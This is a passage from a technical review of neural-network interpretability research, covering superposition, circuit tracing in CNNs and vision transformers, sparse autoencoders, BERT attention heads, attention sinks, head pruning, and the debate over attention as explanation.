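When only a dog is present, the formula gives 1 for the dog and 0 for the other five features. When a dog and a car appear together, all four units are active and the formula gives 1 for all six features, including absent ones such as the clock. The method therefore works only if the features rarely occur together, which is true of many pairs of things in photographs.

The general argument is geometric. A layer with *n* units has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, and features stored along these directions don't interfere. But if the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *n*. In a layer of 500 units, two directions chosen at random typically differ from a right angle by only two or three degrees. A network that tolerates a little interference can therefore store far more features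 than it has units.

This makes superposition possible and useful, but the car circuit is a single example, and the idea that training produced it because it saves neurons is a guess. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) also ask what justifies a diagram that shows a car being built from a few chosen inputs and leaves out every other connection. They developed a way to choose the connections automatically and measure what is lost by leaving out the rest.

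### Pulling the meanings apart

Their method removes kernels, the small grids of weights that each connect one channel to another. To estimate how much the target unit depends on a kernel, they multiply the kernel's output at every position by the derivative of the unit's activation with respect to that output, then average the absolute values. They keep the highest-scoring kernels and delete the rest, without retraining. One unit in AlexNet's third layer had 12,864 kernels leading to it, and a circuit of only 13 produced activations that correlated closely with the original ones. The circuit appeared to detect a magenta dot, although the unit's synthesised image suggested something much more complicated.

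The same method can test whether a polysemantic neuron has a hidden common trigger. Hamblin and colleagues chose a fifth-layer unit that responded to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If both contain some pattern that people fail to notice, the circuit of kernels that preserves the response to terriers should also preserve the response to cylinders. But as the researchers removed kernels, each category's circuit lost its response to the other category well before it lost the response to its own. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels and diverged after that. When the researchers split the images into two random halves, each with terriers and cylinders, the circuits for the two halves were nearly the same.

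This is good evidence against a common trigger in that unit, but weaker evidence about networks in general, because the researchers had searched for units whose top images fell into distinct groups and had trained this AlexNet with a penalty that favours sparse connections. Separate circuits also don't prove that a unit has unrelated meanings. Another unit in the study detected concentric circles, which are ordinarily a single concept, yet the circuits for two arcs at different angles shared less than a tenth of their kernels.

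### Do other networks learn the same features?

Tracing circuits takes a lot of work, so it matters whether the universality claim in *Zoom In* is true and the results apply beyond one network. Earlier researchers had found highly correlated units in separately trained networks, but correlated units can detect different things, such as fur and dog bodies. Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to characterise particular features, find them in many models, and then check that the same pattern of weights connects them. Their own evidence was anecdotal and fell short of this. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a version of ResNet, and a few such low-level features in networks trained on scenes instead of objects.

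The second of these features is the more interesting test because nobody on the team had expected it. Fifteen units in mixed3a respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse or smooth one on the other. Typical triggers include a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background and the brushed metal of a music player beside its shiny screen. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, the units also fire at changes of texture within an object, so they detect more than object boundaries.

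The strongest inputs to all fifteen come from the same two groups of earlier units, one for fine patterns and one for coarse patterns, whatever their orientation. Write F for the response to fine patterns and C for the response to coarse ones. A unit that wants fine detail on the left then computes roughly

$$\max\big(0,\;(F_{\text{left}}-F_{\text{right}})+(C_{\text{right}}-C_{\text{left}})\big)$$

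If the response to each pattern is 1, feathers on the left and blur on the right give a total of 2, while feathers on both sides give 0. The other detectors use the same two inputs, arranged at different angles. In the next layer, eight of the 20 units with the largest weights from these detectors help find boundaries, and they mostly ignore which side has the finer pattern.

The researchers found individual units of this kind in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. They also examined the incoming weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3 and found the same two ingredients. That comes close to what Olah and colleagues had asked for, although it covers only one step of a circuit. All these networks are convolutional and were trained on photographs, so the result is little evidence about other designs. Universality also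 remained mostly untested for the later, more complicated features.

### A similar cell in the mouse

Some neuroscientists had suggested to Olah's team that high-low frequency detectors might exist in animals. Olah and colleagues wrote that correctly predicting an unknown feature of the brain from an artificial network would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported something similar in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed 5,100 ImageNet photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response. They then used feature visualisation on this network to synthesise the image that should excite a neuron most, along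 with 20 images that should excite it almost as much, within 15 per cent, but look as different from one another as possible. The next day they showed the images to the same neurons. In the main test of 500 neurons, the varied images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the best image, compared with the predicted 85 per cent.

For many neurons, one part of the image stayed the same across the varied images, while the other showed different crops of a single texture. About three-quarters of the neurons preferred finer detail in the part that varied. The researchers also used the network to predict responses to bird outlines filled with striped patterns, and 99 per cent of the modelled neurons preferred an image that contained a boundary. For 39 per cent, the two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in how fine the stripes were.

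Ding and colleagues say that this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors of artificial networks. The resemblance is partial, because the detectors in InceptionV1 respond to fine patterns in general, whereas the mouse neurons were selective about both halves. Replacing the texture with one that suited another neuron cut the response to 74 per cent, and replacing the fixed pattern with part of a random photograph cut it to 55 per cent. The striped-bird results also come from the predictive network alone, and a convolutional network could introduce preferences that the neurons lack. In an earlier version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2025) suggested that "universal visual representations" govern biological and artificial systems. In the published paper, they say only that the two may share a common feature for detecting boundaries,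 which fits the evidence better.

The mouse data also don't yet include a matching circuit. The researchers combined recordings with a wiring map of mouse cortex and found that neurons tended to tolerate more variation than the neurons that sent them input. But they analyzed the outputs of only 19 neurons, and they left how several inputs combine to produce a two-part neuron for future work.

### Neurons for people and ideas, and one that nobody found

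Goh and colleagues looked for features more abstract than curves and textures. Their paper *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), which Rohin Shah summarised in the Alignment Newsletter, studied the image side of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. One neuron responded to photographs and sketches of Spider-Man, to the word "spider" written in an image, and to other characters from the same films and comics. Another responded to "thank you" written in English, French, German or Spanish. Some associations were troubling, such as a terrorism neuron that responded to images of the Middle East.

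These neurons have many triggers, but the triggers are related, unlike cat legs and car fronts. They also show that a unit can respond to the same idea in very different kinds of image. Training a vision network only on object labels does less to encourage this. Because CLIP is sensitive to writing, it classified an apple as an iPod with near certainty when the researchers taped a label reading "iPod" to it. Shah cautions that the test forces CLIP to pick one label for a picture that contains both an apple and the word, and more descriptive captions make the error much less common.

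CLIP can often recognise that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes which part of the city, but Goh and colleagues couldn't find a San Francisco neuron or a simple combination of "California" and "city". Superposition would explain this, since the feature could be spread over many units, none devoted to it. But a failed search is weak evidence for any particular explanation, and researchers needed a way to look for directions without guessing in advance which units to combine.

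### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

A sparse autoencoder is such a method. It takes the list of activations *x* at one position in a layer and tries to rebuild it as a sum of learned directions:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each d_i is a fixed direction, f_i(x) is how strongly that feature is present in this image, and b is a constant. There are more features than units, so many sums could give the same *x*. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of the feature activations, each multiplied by the length of its direction. Without the lengths, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and stretching the directions. The penalty favours sums with few active features. In the toy layer above, an autoencoder should ideally find the six pairs, because describing a dog as one feature incurs a smaller penalty than describing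 it as two units.

Gorton applied this to the first five layers that the Circuits team had studied, training on 5 billion activation lists from ImageNet. In mixed3b, the autoencoder had eight features for every unit it reconstructed, and it recovered the missing curve orientations described earlier. The method also clarified some units that had confused the team. One second-layer unit, which the team could not categorise, broke down into features for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. A boundary detector that preferred fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and one specifically for fur. Gorton checked photographs from ten bands of activation to avoid being misled by the strongest examples.

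The curve results are the most convincing, because Gorton could test the new features with drawn curves of known orientation. The other results depend more on a reader's judgment of the images. Gorton studied only early layers, so the work didn't cover the neuron for cats and cars, which is several layers further on. The paper provides a better list of parts for describing circuits, but it doesn't trace how features in one layer build those in the next.

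### Tracing edges in vision transformers

By 2026, researchers were looking for circuits in vision transformers, which have attention heads and MLP layers instead of grids of convolutional weights. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) treat each head and each MLP layer as a node. An edge is the contribution one node makes to another's input through the residual stream. A node may do several jobs, so removing it can disrupt all of them, while removing an edge cuts only one of the node's connections.

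To find a circuit for zebras, their method, Vi-CD, starts with photographs that the model classifies correctly. Each has a second version in which software has cut out the animal and filled the gap with plausible background. The program runs the model on both versions and then tests the edges one after another. It replaces the contribution along an edge with the value from the zebra-free image, and if the score for "zebra" hardly changes, it drops that edge for good. For a circuit E, the input to a node *v* is

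$$\text{in}_v=\sum_{u\to v\,\in\,E} r_u(x)\;+\sum_{u\to v\,\notin\,E} r_u(\tilde{x})$$

where r_u is the contribution of node *u*, *x* is the original photograph and x̃ is the version without the zebra.

On a standard vision transformer, ViT-B, circuits that kept fewer than 10 per cent of the edges had nearly perfect accuracy on their class. They were about a tenth the size of equally accurate circuits from the best competing method, which uses gradients to estimate each edge's importance. But accuracy was measured only on photographs of the target class, so a circuit that called every animal a zebra would also score well. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that the combined circuits for two classes could tell those classes apart.

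They also intervened on circuits involved in the kind of labelling error that Goh and colleagues had found in CLIP. They compared images with and without misleading text to find the edges that carried the text's effect. They then estimated how the text shifted the contributions along those edges, and subtracted that shift while the model ran. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. The intervention also largely defeated the attack when the text was around the border, but clean accuracy fell from 57.1 to 49.9 per cent. Random circuits of the same size didn't produce the same pattern, which is good evidence that the chosen edges matter.

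Different samples of photographs gave different circuits for the same class that shared 60 to 80 per cent of their combined edges. Żukowska and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If two edges carry the same information, the program can drop either one but must then keep the other, and small differences between photographs may determine which one it keeps. A circuit found this way is sufficient for the task, but it may be one of several. The search is also slow, because the program must test every edge at least once.

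This method covers much more of a model's behaviour than the curve circuit does, but explains less about each step. A weight between two curve detectors is one number with a role researchers can interpret, whereas an edge in a vision transformer carries a vector, which can hold many features in superposition. Knowing that an edge matters for recognising zebras doesn't show whether it carries stripes, legs or a feature with no name. Żukowska and colleagues suggest combining edges with an analysis of the neurons inside them.

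## Attention heads in BERT and translation models: what they attend to, and what happens without them

An attention head in a language model computes an attention pattern for every sentence, which researchers can read, whereas vision researchers had to synthesise images or trace weights before they had anything to interpret. After BERT appeared, many researchers began with these patterns, while others removed heads and measured how much worse the model performed. They found that some heads follow grammatical relations closely, yet a model can lose most of its heads and still work.

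### The 144 heads of BERT

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied the "base" version of BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They name each head by layer and number, so 8-10 is head 10 in layer 8. BERT learned to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one passage follows another. Its input therefore begins with a special start token and has a special separator token after each passage.

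The researchers ran BERT on 1,000 segments of Wikipedia, each up to 128 tokens long, and averaged the attention patterns. Most heads gave little attention to the current token. A few simple habits kept recurring:

- Five heads, in layers 1, 2, 3 and 6, gave more than half of their attention to the next token.
- Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, gave more than half to the previous token.
- Some heads, mostly in the lower layers, spread their attention so widely that no word got more than about 10 per cent. The output of such a head is roughly an average over the sentence.
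- In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators. There are two of these in a segment, so an even spread would give each about 1/128 and the pair about 1/64.

Early layers favoured the start token in a similar way, and the deepest layers favoured full stops and commas.

### Scoring a head against a grammatical relation

Other heads seemed to follow grammar. In "She baked a cake", "cake" is the direct object of "baked", and "a" is the determiner of "cake". In this kind of grammar, called dependency grammar, each word except the main one depends on exactly one other word. Clark and colleagues tested the heads on *Wall Street Journal* articles with these links already marked:

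1. They turned attention between tokens into attention between words. If BERT had split a word into pieces, they added up the attention going to the pieces and averaged the attention coming from them.
2. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's guess, ignoring the special tokens.
3. For each relation, they counted how often the guess was right. They tried both directions, from the dependent word to the word it depends on and the reverse.

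This test involves no training, so a good score can't come from a classifier that learned grammar during the test. But a head can score well just because English word order is regular, so the researchers compared each head with a rule that always picks the word a fixed distance away, using the distance that worked best for each grammatical relation.

| Relation | Best head | Accuracy | Fixed-distance rule |
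|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("a" → "cake") | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object ("cake" → "baked") | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary ("was" → "eaten") | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Possessive ("her" → "cake") | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Object of a preposition ("in" → "oven") | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject ("she" → "baked") | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying a noun ("apple" → "cake") | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
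| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Head 4-10 handles about 70 per cent of noun modifiers correctly, but so does a rule that always picks the next word. For direct objects, an attention head beats a fixed-distance rule by almost 47 points, a gap too large for fixed distances to explain.

However, a slightly smarter rule might close much of that gap. Clark and colleagues compared the heads only with rules that pick a word at a fixed distance. A head that attended from each noun to the nearest verb on its left would find many direct objects without any further analysis of the sentence. Their results show that head 8-10 distinguishes kinds of word and tends to reach the right verb, but not how it finds that verb.

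The researchers compared the heads with stronger rules when they tested coreference, which means deciding which earlier phrase a later one refers to (for example, that "her" refers to "the lawyer"). Head 5-4 did well for a single head that nobody had trained for the task, giving most attention to a correct earlier mention 65 per cent of the time. Picking the nearest mention was right 27 per cent of the time, and picking the nearest one with the same main word was right 52 per cent of the time. Four hand-written rules, which checked for matching words and then for number and gender, did slightly better than the head, at 69 per cent. The head was nearly as good as the rules on ordinary noun phrases (58 against 60 per cent), where it may be matching synonyms.

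### No single head parses a sentence

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) asked a broader version of the question in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* They used two larger models: the 384-head version of BERT, and RoBERTa, a refined BERT trained for longer on more text. They report the best head for each relation, and one of 384 heads might score well by luck. As a control, they also tested a BERT with random weights, whose best head could benefit from luck in the same way.

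| Relation | BERT-large (uncased) | RoBERTa | Fixed-distance rule | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 96.3% | 74.4% | 56.7% | 12.6% |
| Direct object | 86.4% | 69.3% | 40.5% | 12.9% |
| Subject | 60.7% | 50.2% | 40.4% | 16.8% |
| Adjective | 84.0% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 11.1% |
| Adverb | 62.6% | 58.5% | 57.6% | 11.8% |

The specialist heads that Clark and colleagues found are therefore not peculiar to one model. But Htut and colleagues also looked for a generalist, a head whose attention pattern contains the whole grammatical structure of a sentence. They treated each pattern as a network of weighted links between words and computed the tree with the largest total weight, giving the program the correct root. The best trees were usually only a little better than those made by linking every word to its neighbour, a rule that was not given the root. They concluded that no head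 parses whole sentences, and that attention weights may reveal little of the syntax these models are known to learn.

The second part of that conclusion holds only when heads are taken one at a time. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier that combined the patterns of all 144 heads, and it found the correct parent for 61 per cent of words. A version that also used standard word vectors to weight the heads differently for each pair of words reached 77 per cent. By comparison, a classifier using word vectors and the distances between words, but no attention patterns, reached 58 per cent, and one using attention patterns from a BERT with mostly random weights reached 30. So the patterns together contain a good deal of information about syntax. But the classifier learned from labelled sentences, and its success doesn't mean that BERT itself combines the heads in that way.

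Further training changed the heads less than one might expect. Htut and colleagues found that the heads' scores for identifying grammatical relations hardly changed in a BERT trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. In a second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the best score for clauses that act as subjects rose from 48.1 to 63.0 per cent, while scores for most short-range relations fell slightly.

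### Attention to separators as a way of doing nothing

The softmax likely explains why so much attention goes to separators, which carry almost no meaning. The weights in each row of an attention pattern must add up to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. Head 8-10 links direct objects to their verbs, but it must still put its weight somewhere when the current word is an adverb like "quickly". In this head, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues suggest that separators serve as a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.

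They considered another explanation, that the separator collects a summary of the passage for other heads to use. If so, attention from the separator should spread over the whole passage. Instead, more than 90 per cent of it went to the two separators.

They also measured how sensitive BERT's training loss L is to each attention weight. Call the weight from position i to position j α_ij, the head's output at position i o_i, and the value vector at position j v_j. Treating the weights as free to vary separately, the derivative is

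$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i}\cdot v_j$$

For separators, this became very small from layer 5 onwards, where attention to them also became high. A little more or less attention to a separator would hardly change BERT's predictions. Based on the formula, one possible reason is that the separator's value vector is short.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) checked those lengths in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They rewrote a head's output as a sum of weighted vectors, where f(x_j) is what remains of token j after the head has applied its value and output matrices:

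$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

A token's contribution then depends on the length of α_ij f(x_j), not on the attention weight α_ij alone. A separator with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.2 contributes a vector of length 0.18. A noun with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 4 contributes a vector of length 0.4, more than twice as much.

BERT worked much like this example. On nearly the same kind of Wikipedia text, separators received large weights but made small contributions. The rank correlation between a separator's weight and the length of its vector was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens, so short vectors largely offset the large weights. BERT also seems to reduce the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length (rarer words had longer vectors) but only 0.06 with attention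 weight.

*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) approached the same problem by removing the part of each attention pattern that the value vectors cancel. If two words have identical value vectors, moving attention from one to the other changes nothing. The remaining attention weighted separators and punctuation differently, and gave more weight to linguistic features. BERT's start token contributed little by Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, but not by this one. The evidence that attention to separators is a no-op is fairly strong, and it means that a plot of raw attention weights can be dominated by attention that has almost no effect. This problem is separate from the later dispute about whether such weights explain a prediction.

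### Attention sinks

Newer language models do much the same thing, usually with the first token of the text. Researchers working on models for long streams of text named such tokens attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines them as tokens that receive a very large share of attention but carry very little content, and counts BERT's special tokens as an early case. In LLaMA and other widely used models, according to the survey, the first token frequently gets the most attention in 98 per cent of heads.

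The first token is a convenient place for unused attention because every position in a next-token model can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that attention therefore never brings it information from other tokens. If every text begins with the same start token, that token's vector is always the same, and a head can learn to give it a value vector near zero.

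If the softmax causes sinks, a different function should weaken them. One candidate, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Suppose three tokens are all irrelevant to a head, and each gets a score of −4. Ordinary softmax still gives each a weight of one third, while softmax-1 gives each about 0.017, for a total of about 0.05. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) compared the two functions in a simplified mathematical model. With ordinary softmax, heads that had not found the relevant token passed on noise from irrelevant ones, and softmax-1 reduced this noise.

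The remedy has worked less consistently in large models. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) gave each head an explicit learned sink, a design used in OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The learned sink absorbed most of the unused attention in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink. The final model omitted the learned sink, partly because it added complexity. So the need to put unused attention somewhere probably doesn't fully explain why heads attend to the first token, or else training doesn't always teach them to use the learned sink instead.

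Researchers also disagree about whether sinks are useless. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that sinks in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 are almost never on the first token, and that interfering with them did not reduce image quality. But *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* discusses a possible benefit, which is that sinks slow the rate at which token vectors become alike over many layers. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent research on models that combine images and text, in which sinks seem to hold global information that affects the output. A fixed start token in a next-token model can't hold a summary of the text after it, because it can't attend to that text. Sinks on later tokens or image patches could hold a summary of what they attend to, so the no-op reading may be right for only some sinks.

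### Heads that are idle on one kind of text

An attention head may be idle only on some texts, in which case removing it should harm the model only on others. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) examined head 26 in layer 16 of a language model. Most of the head's attention went to a sink on Wikipedia articles, but not on computer code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code but hardly affected its predictions on Wikipedia.

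Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for inactive heads more widely in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. They tested 12 rules for identifying these heads in 14 models, choosing heads separately for each input and setting their outputs to zero. On average, they could switch off more than 12 per cent of heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, within one percentage point of the original. The best rule was based on the length of a head's output vector compared with others in the same layer, and didn't use attention weights. A rule based on attention to the first token missed more than 7 per cent of heads that were inactive. For example, a head can appear active in a plot of its attention pattern but produce little output because it spreads its attention over several tokens with tiny value vectors.

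### Three head roles, and pruning with gates

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied both what heads attend to and what happens without them in the same models, which translated from English into Russian, German or French. A translation transformer has an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation. Encoder heads attend within the source sentence. Some decoder heads attend within the translation so far, and others attend from the translation to the source. Each encoder in the study had 48 heads, eight in each of six layers.

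They first estimated each head's importance by tracing the score of the model's chosen word back through the network and dividing it among the components that contributed to it. A few heads in each layer accounted for much more than the rest. The researchers identified three roles among them:

- A positional head puts its largest weight on the same neighbouring position, just before or just after the current word, at least 90 per cent of the time.
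- A syntactic head follows a grammatical relation with accuracy at least 10 per cent higher than a fixed-distance rule.
- A rare-word head points to the least common words in the sentence. Each model had one in its first layer, where it was by far the most important head. In a model trained on film subtitles, it picked the rarest word 66 per cent of the time, leaving out sentences made up entirely of very common words.

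The training text affected how well heads learned a role. In English–Russian models, the best head for finding a verb's subject scored 77 per cent after training on subtitles and 45 per cent after training on a more formal collection. Subtitles contain many more sentences about "I" and "you", and Russian verbs change form with grammatical person, so the researchers suspect that finding the subject was more useful for translating subtitles.

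To learn whether the remaining heads mattered, they multiplied each head's output by a gate g_i, where 1 leaves the head as it is and 0 removes it. They then continued training with a penalty on open gates. The number of open gates jumps by whole steps, so gradient methods can't reduce it directly. The researchers made each gate random during training and penalised the probability that it was open:

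$$L=L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_{i}\big(1-P(g_i=0)\big)$$

Suppose λ is 0.1. If closing a gate for certain raises the translation loss by 0.02, the total falls by 0.08 and training tends to close the gate. If closing it raises the loss by 0.3, the gate stays open. In practice, almost all gates ended up fully open or fully closed, and a larger λ removed more heads.

Removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches human ones, by 0.15. The subtitle model stayed within 0.25 BLEU of its original score with four encoder heads. Heads with recognised roles were removed last, and a model reduced to 17 encoder heads still had every role. Voita's paper reports that positional heads were among the most important, by both the importance estimates and the order of pruning. A recent review by Kadem and Zheng (2026),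 *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, says they were among the least important.

The researchers then pruned heads from all three kinds of attention together and trained models of the same reduced shapes from scratch. The table gives the English–Russian results on the more formal text.

| Heads left (encoder / decoder / decoder to source) | Total | BLEU after pruning | BLEU when trained from scratch |
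|---|---|---|---|
| 48 / 48 / 48 | 144 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| 14 / 31 / 30 | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 12 / 21 / 25 | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 8 / 13 / 15 | 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 5 / 9 / 12 | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

The last column suggests that spare heads help a model learn, even if the finished model can do without them. Voita and colleagues think a head is less likely to acquire a useful role when training starts with only a few heads.

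### Removing heads without retraining

Voita and colleagues let the encoder adjust as they removed its heads. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) left all the weights unchanged and set the outputs of heads to zero. They used a larger English–French translation model with 16 heads per layer, and a BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

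Researchers first removed the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder, one at a time. Only eight of these removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of the eight improved it. The largest loss was 0.53 from a starting score of 36.05. At the significance level they used, about one of the 96 removals would appear significant by chance. The heads that mattered most on the standard test also tended to matter most on text from a different source.

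They then kept only the best head in a layer and removed the others. In BERT, doing this to any one layer caused no significant loss in performance. Most layers of the translation model could also be cut to one head, but doing so in the last layer of attention from the decoder to the source lowered the model's score by 13.56 BLEU. This kind of attention carries information from the source sentence to the translation, and Voita's gates also tended to preserve it.

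These tests changed one layer at a time. To remove heads from the whole model, Michel and colleagues ranked them by how sensitive the loss is to a multiplier ξ_h on each head's output:

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

Taking the absolute value keeps examples where a head helps from cancelling out those where it hurts. When the lowest-ranked heads were removed first, the translation model could lose about 20 per cent of its heads and BERT about 40 per cent before performance visibly fell, but removing more made it drop sharply. The limit varied with the task, and a BERT trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews could lose up to 60 per cent.

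These limits are much lower than the 38 out of 48 heads that Voita and colleagues removed, and retraining probably explains much of the difference. Michel and colleagues also pruned encoder self-attention by itself. With about a fifth of those heads left, their model's BLEU score was around 30, a loss of roughly six points, while Voita's model lost 0.15 with a similar share left (ten out of 48). The models and languages differ, so the comparison is rough. Removing heads from a fixed model measures how much that model depends on them, while pruning with retraining measures how few heads a similar model needs.

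Both also rely on averages over a whole test set, which can hide a specialized head, as overall accuracy hid the scene classifier's channel for beds. A head for possessives could matter a great deal in sentences that contain one but barely affect the average. The head that is idle on Wikipedia but needed for code is a real example. Zeroing a head can also overstate its importance, because it can produce activations that never occur in normal use, and some of the damage may come from later layers receiving unusual input. Kadem and Zheng describe replacing the head's output with its average instead, which reduces this problem.

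### Heads that cover for one another

A head can also be in use and yet safe to remove. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the score of the right word, and a rival word has a score of 2. Removing one head leaves the right word ahead, 3 to 2, but removing both leaves it behind, 0 to 2. Someone who removed one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, although both raise the right word's score.

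Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same BERT layer often have similar attention patterns. They suggest that one cause might be attention dropout, which randomly sets some attention weights to zero during training and so could make duplicate heads useful. In Voita's translation models, some of the remaining heads took on new roles as others were pruned. For example, some positional heads began to follow grammatical relations as well.

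In *Causal Head Gating* (2025), Nam, Conklin and colleagues found the clearest signs of overlap in newer models, without changing any weights. They fitted a gate between 0 and 1 for every head in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, once with slight pressure to open and once with slight pressure to close. A head whose gate stays open under both pressures helps with the task, and one whose gate stays closed under both interferes with it. If the gate follows the pressure each time, the head is irrelevant to the task.

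On a set of syntax problems, about 63 per cent of heads appeared irrelevant, similar to the older pruning results. But when the researchers repeated the fit ten times from different random starting points, different heads appeared helpful. In the smallest model, 72.1 per cent of heads were helpful in at least one run, but only 1.2 per cent were helpful in all ten. The researchers infer that the model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. Some of the variation could come from noise in the fitting. Results were more consistent on mathematics problems, where 38.3 per cent of heads in the same model were helpful in every run.

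In these experiments, then, an "irrelevant" head is often irrelevant only as long as certain other heads are present. This makes it risky to infer how the original model worked from a pruned one. The remaining heads can perform the task, at least after retraining, but the full model may have divided it differently among its heads.

Theorists have begun to explain why training would produce both specialised and spare heads. In the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, the number of heads that can be removed is roughly the number of heads minus the number of hidden features, so with eight heads and three features, about five are spare. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that dividing a layer's capacity among several heads reduces interference between relations that would otherwise share the same dimensions, until each head becomes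 too small. Michel and colleagues saw the difference between important and spare heads develop as a small translation model trained. After one or two passes through the training data, all heads mattered about equally. From about the tenth pass, up to 40 per cent could be removed while the model kept at least 85 per cent of its BLEU score.

Together, the attention patterns and the removal experiments are good evidence that some heads have specialised jobs and that translation models depend on these heads more than on the rest. The evidence is weaker for BERT's grammatical heads, because Clark and Htut did not remove the heads they had named, and Michel did not report which roles the important heads had. Nam and colleagues also acknowledge that their method identifies heads that matter without revealing what they compute. An attention pattern doesn't show this either. Head 8-10 moves information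 from a verb to its direct object. That information might be the verb's identity, a sign that the word is an object, or something unrelated to grammar. The pattern would look the same in all three cases, because what the head writes depends on its value and output matrices.

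## The dispute over attention as explanation

By 2019, researchers commonly shaded the high-attention words in a sentence and presented them as the reason for the model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) discusses a negative film review that a classifier gave a 0.01 probability of being positive. The classifier placed high attention on the word "waste". The dispute is about whether this attention shows that the classifier judged the review negative because of that word.

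The first tests did not use transformers. Most used a recurrent network with a single attention layer on top. The network reads the text forwards and backwards and produces a hidden state h_t for each word. The attention layer gives each word a weight α_t, with weights that add up to 1, and the classifier receives only the weighted average:

$$h_\alpha=\sum_t \alpha_t h_t,\qquad \hat y=\sigma(\theta\cdot h_\alpha)$$

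Here θ is a list of learned weights, and σ turns the result into a probability. This should be an easy case for using attention as an explanation, because everything the classifier receives has passed through one set of attention weights. But the hidden state at "waste" also contains information from the words around it.

### Correlations and altered weights

If attention reveals which words matter, it should roughly agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared it with two others, the gradient of the output with respect to each word and the change in the output when they left the word out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70 per cent of pairs.

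| Task | Attention and gradients, recurrent network | Attention and leaving words out, recurrent network | Attention and gradients, no mixing of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
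| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The ranges cover the two classes in each task. The last column is for a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Agreement is much better there, so the recurrent network's poor agreement probably comes mainly from its mixing of words.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a long text contains many irrelevant words, and that the arbitrary ranking of these words could lower τ. But this noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and the effects of leaving words out, and those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than with attention on almost every dataset. Jain and Wallace also say that neither measure is the ground truth.

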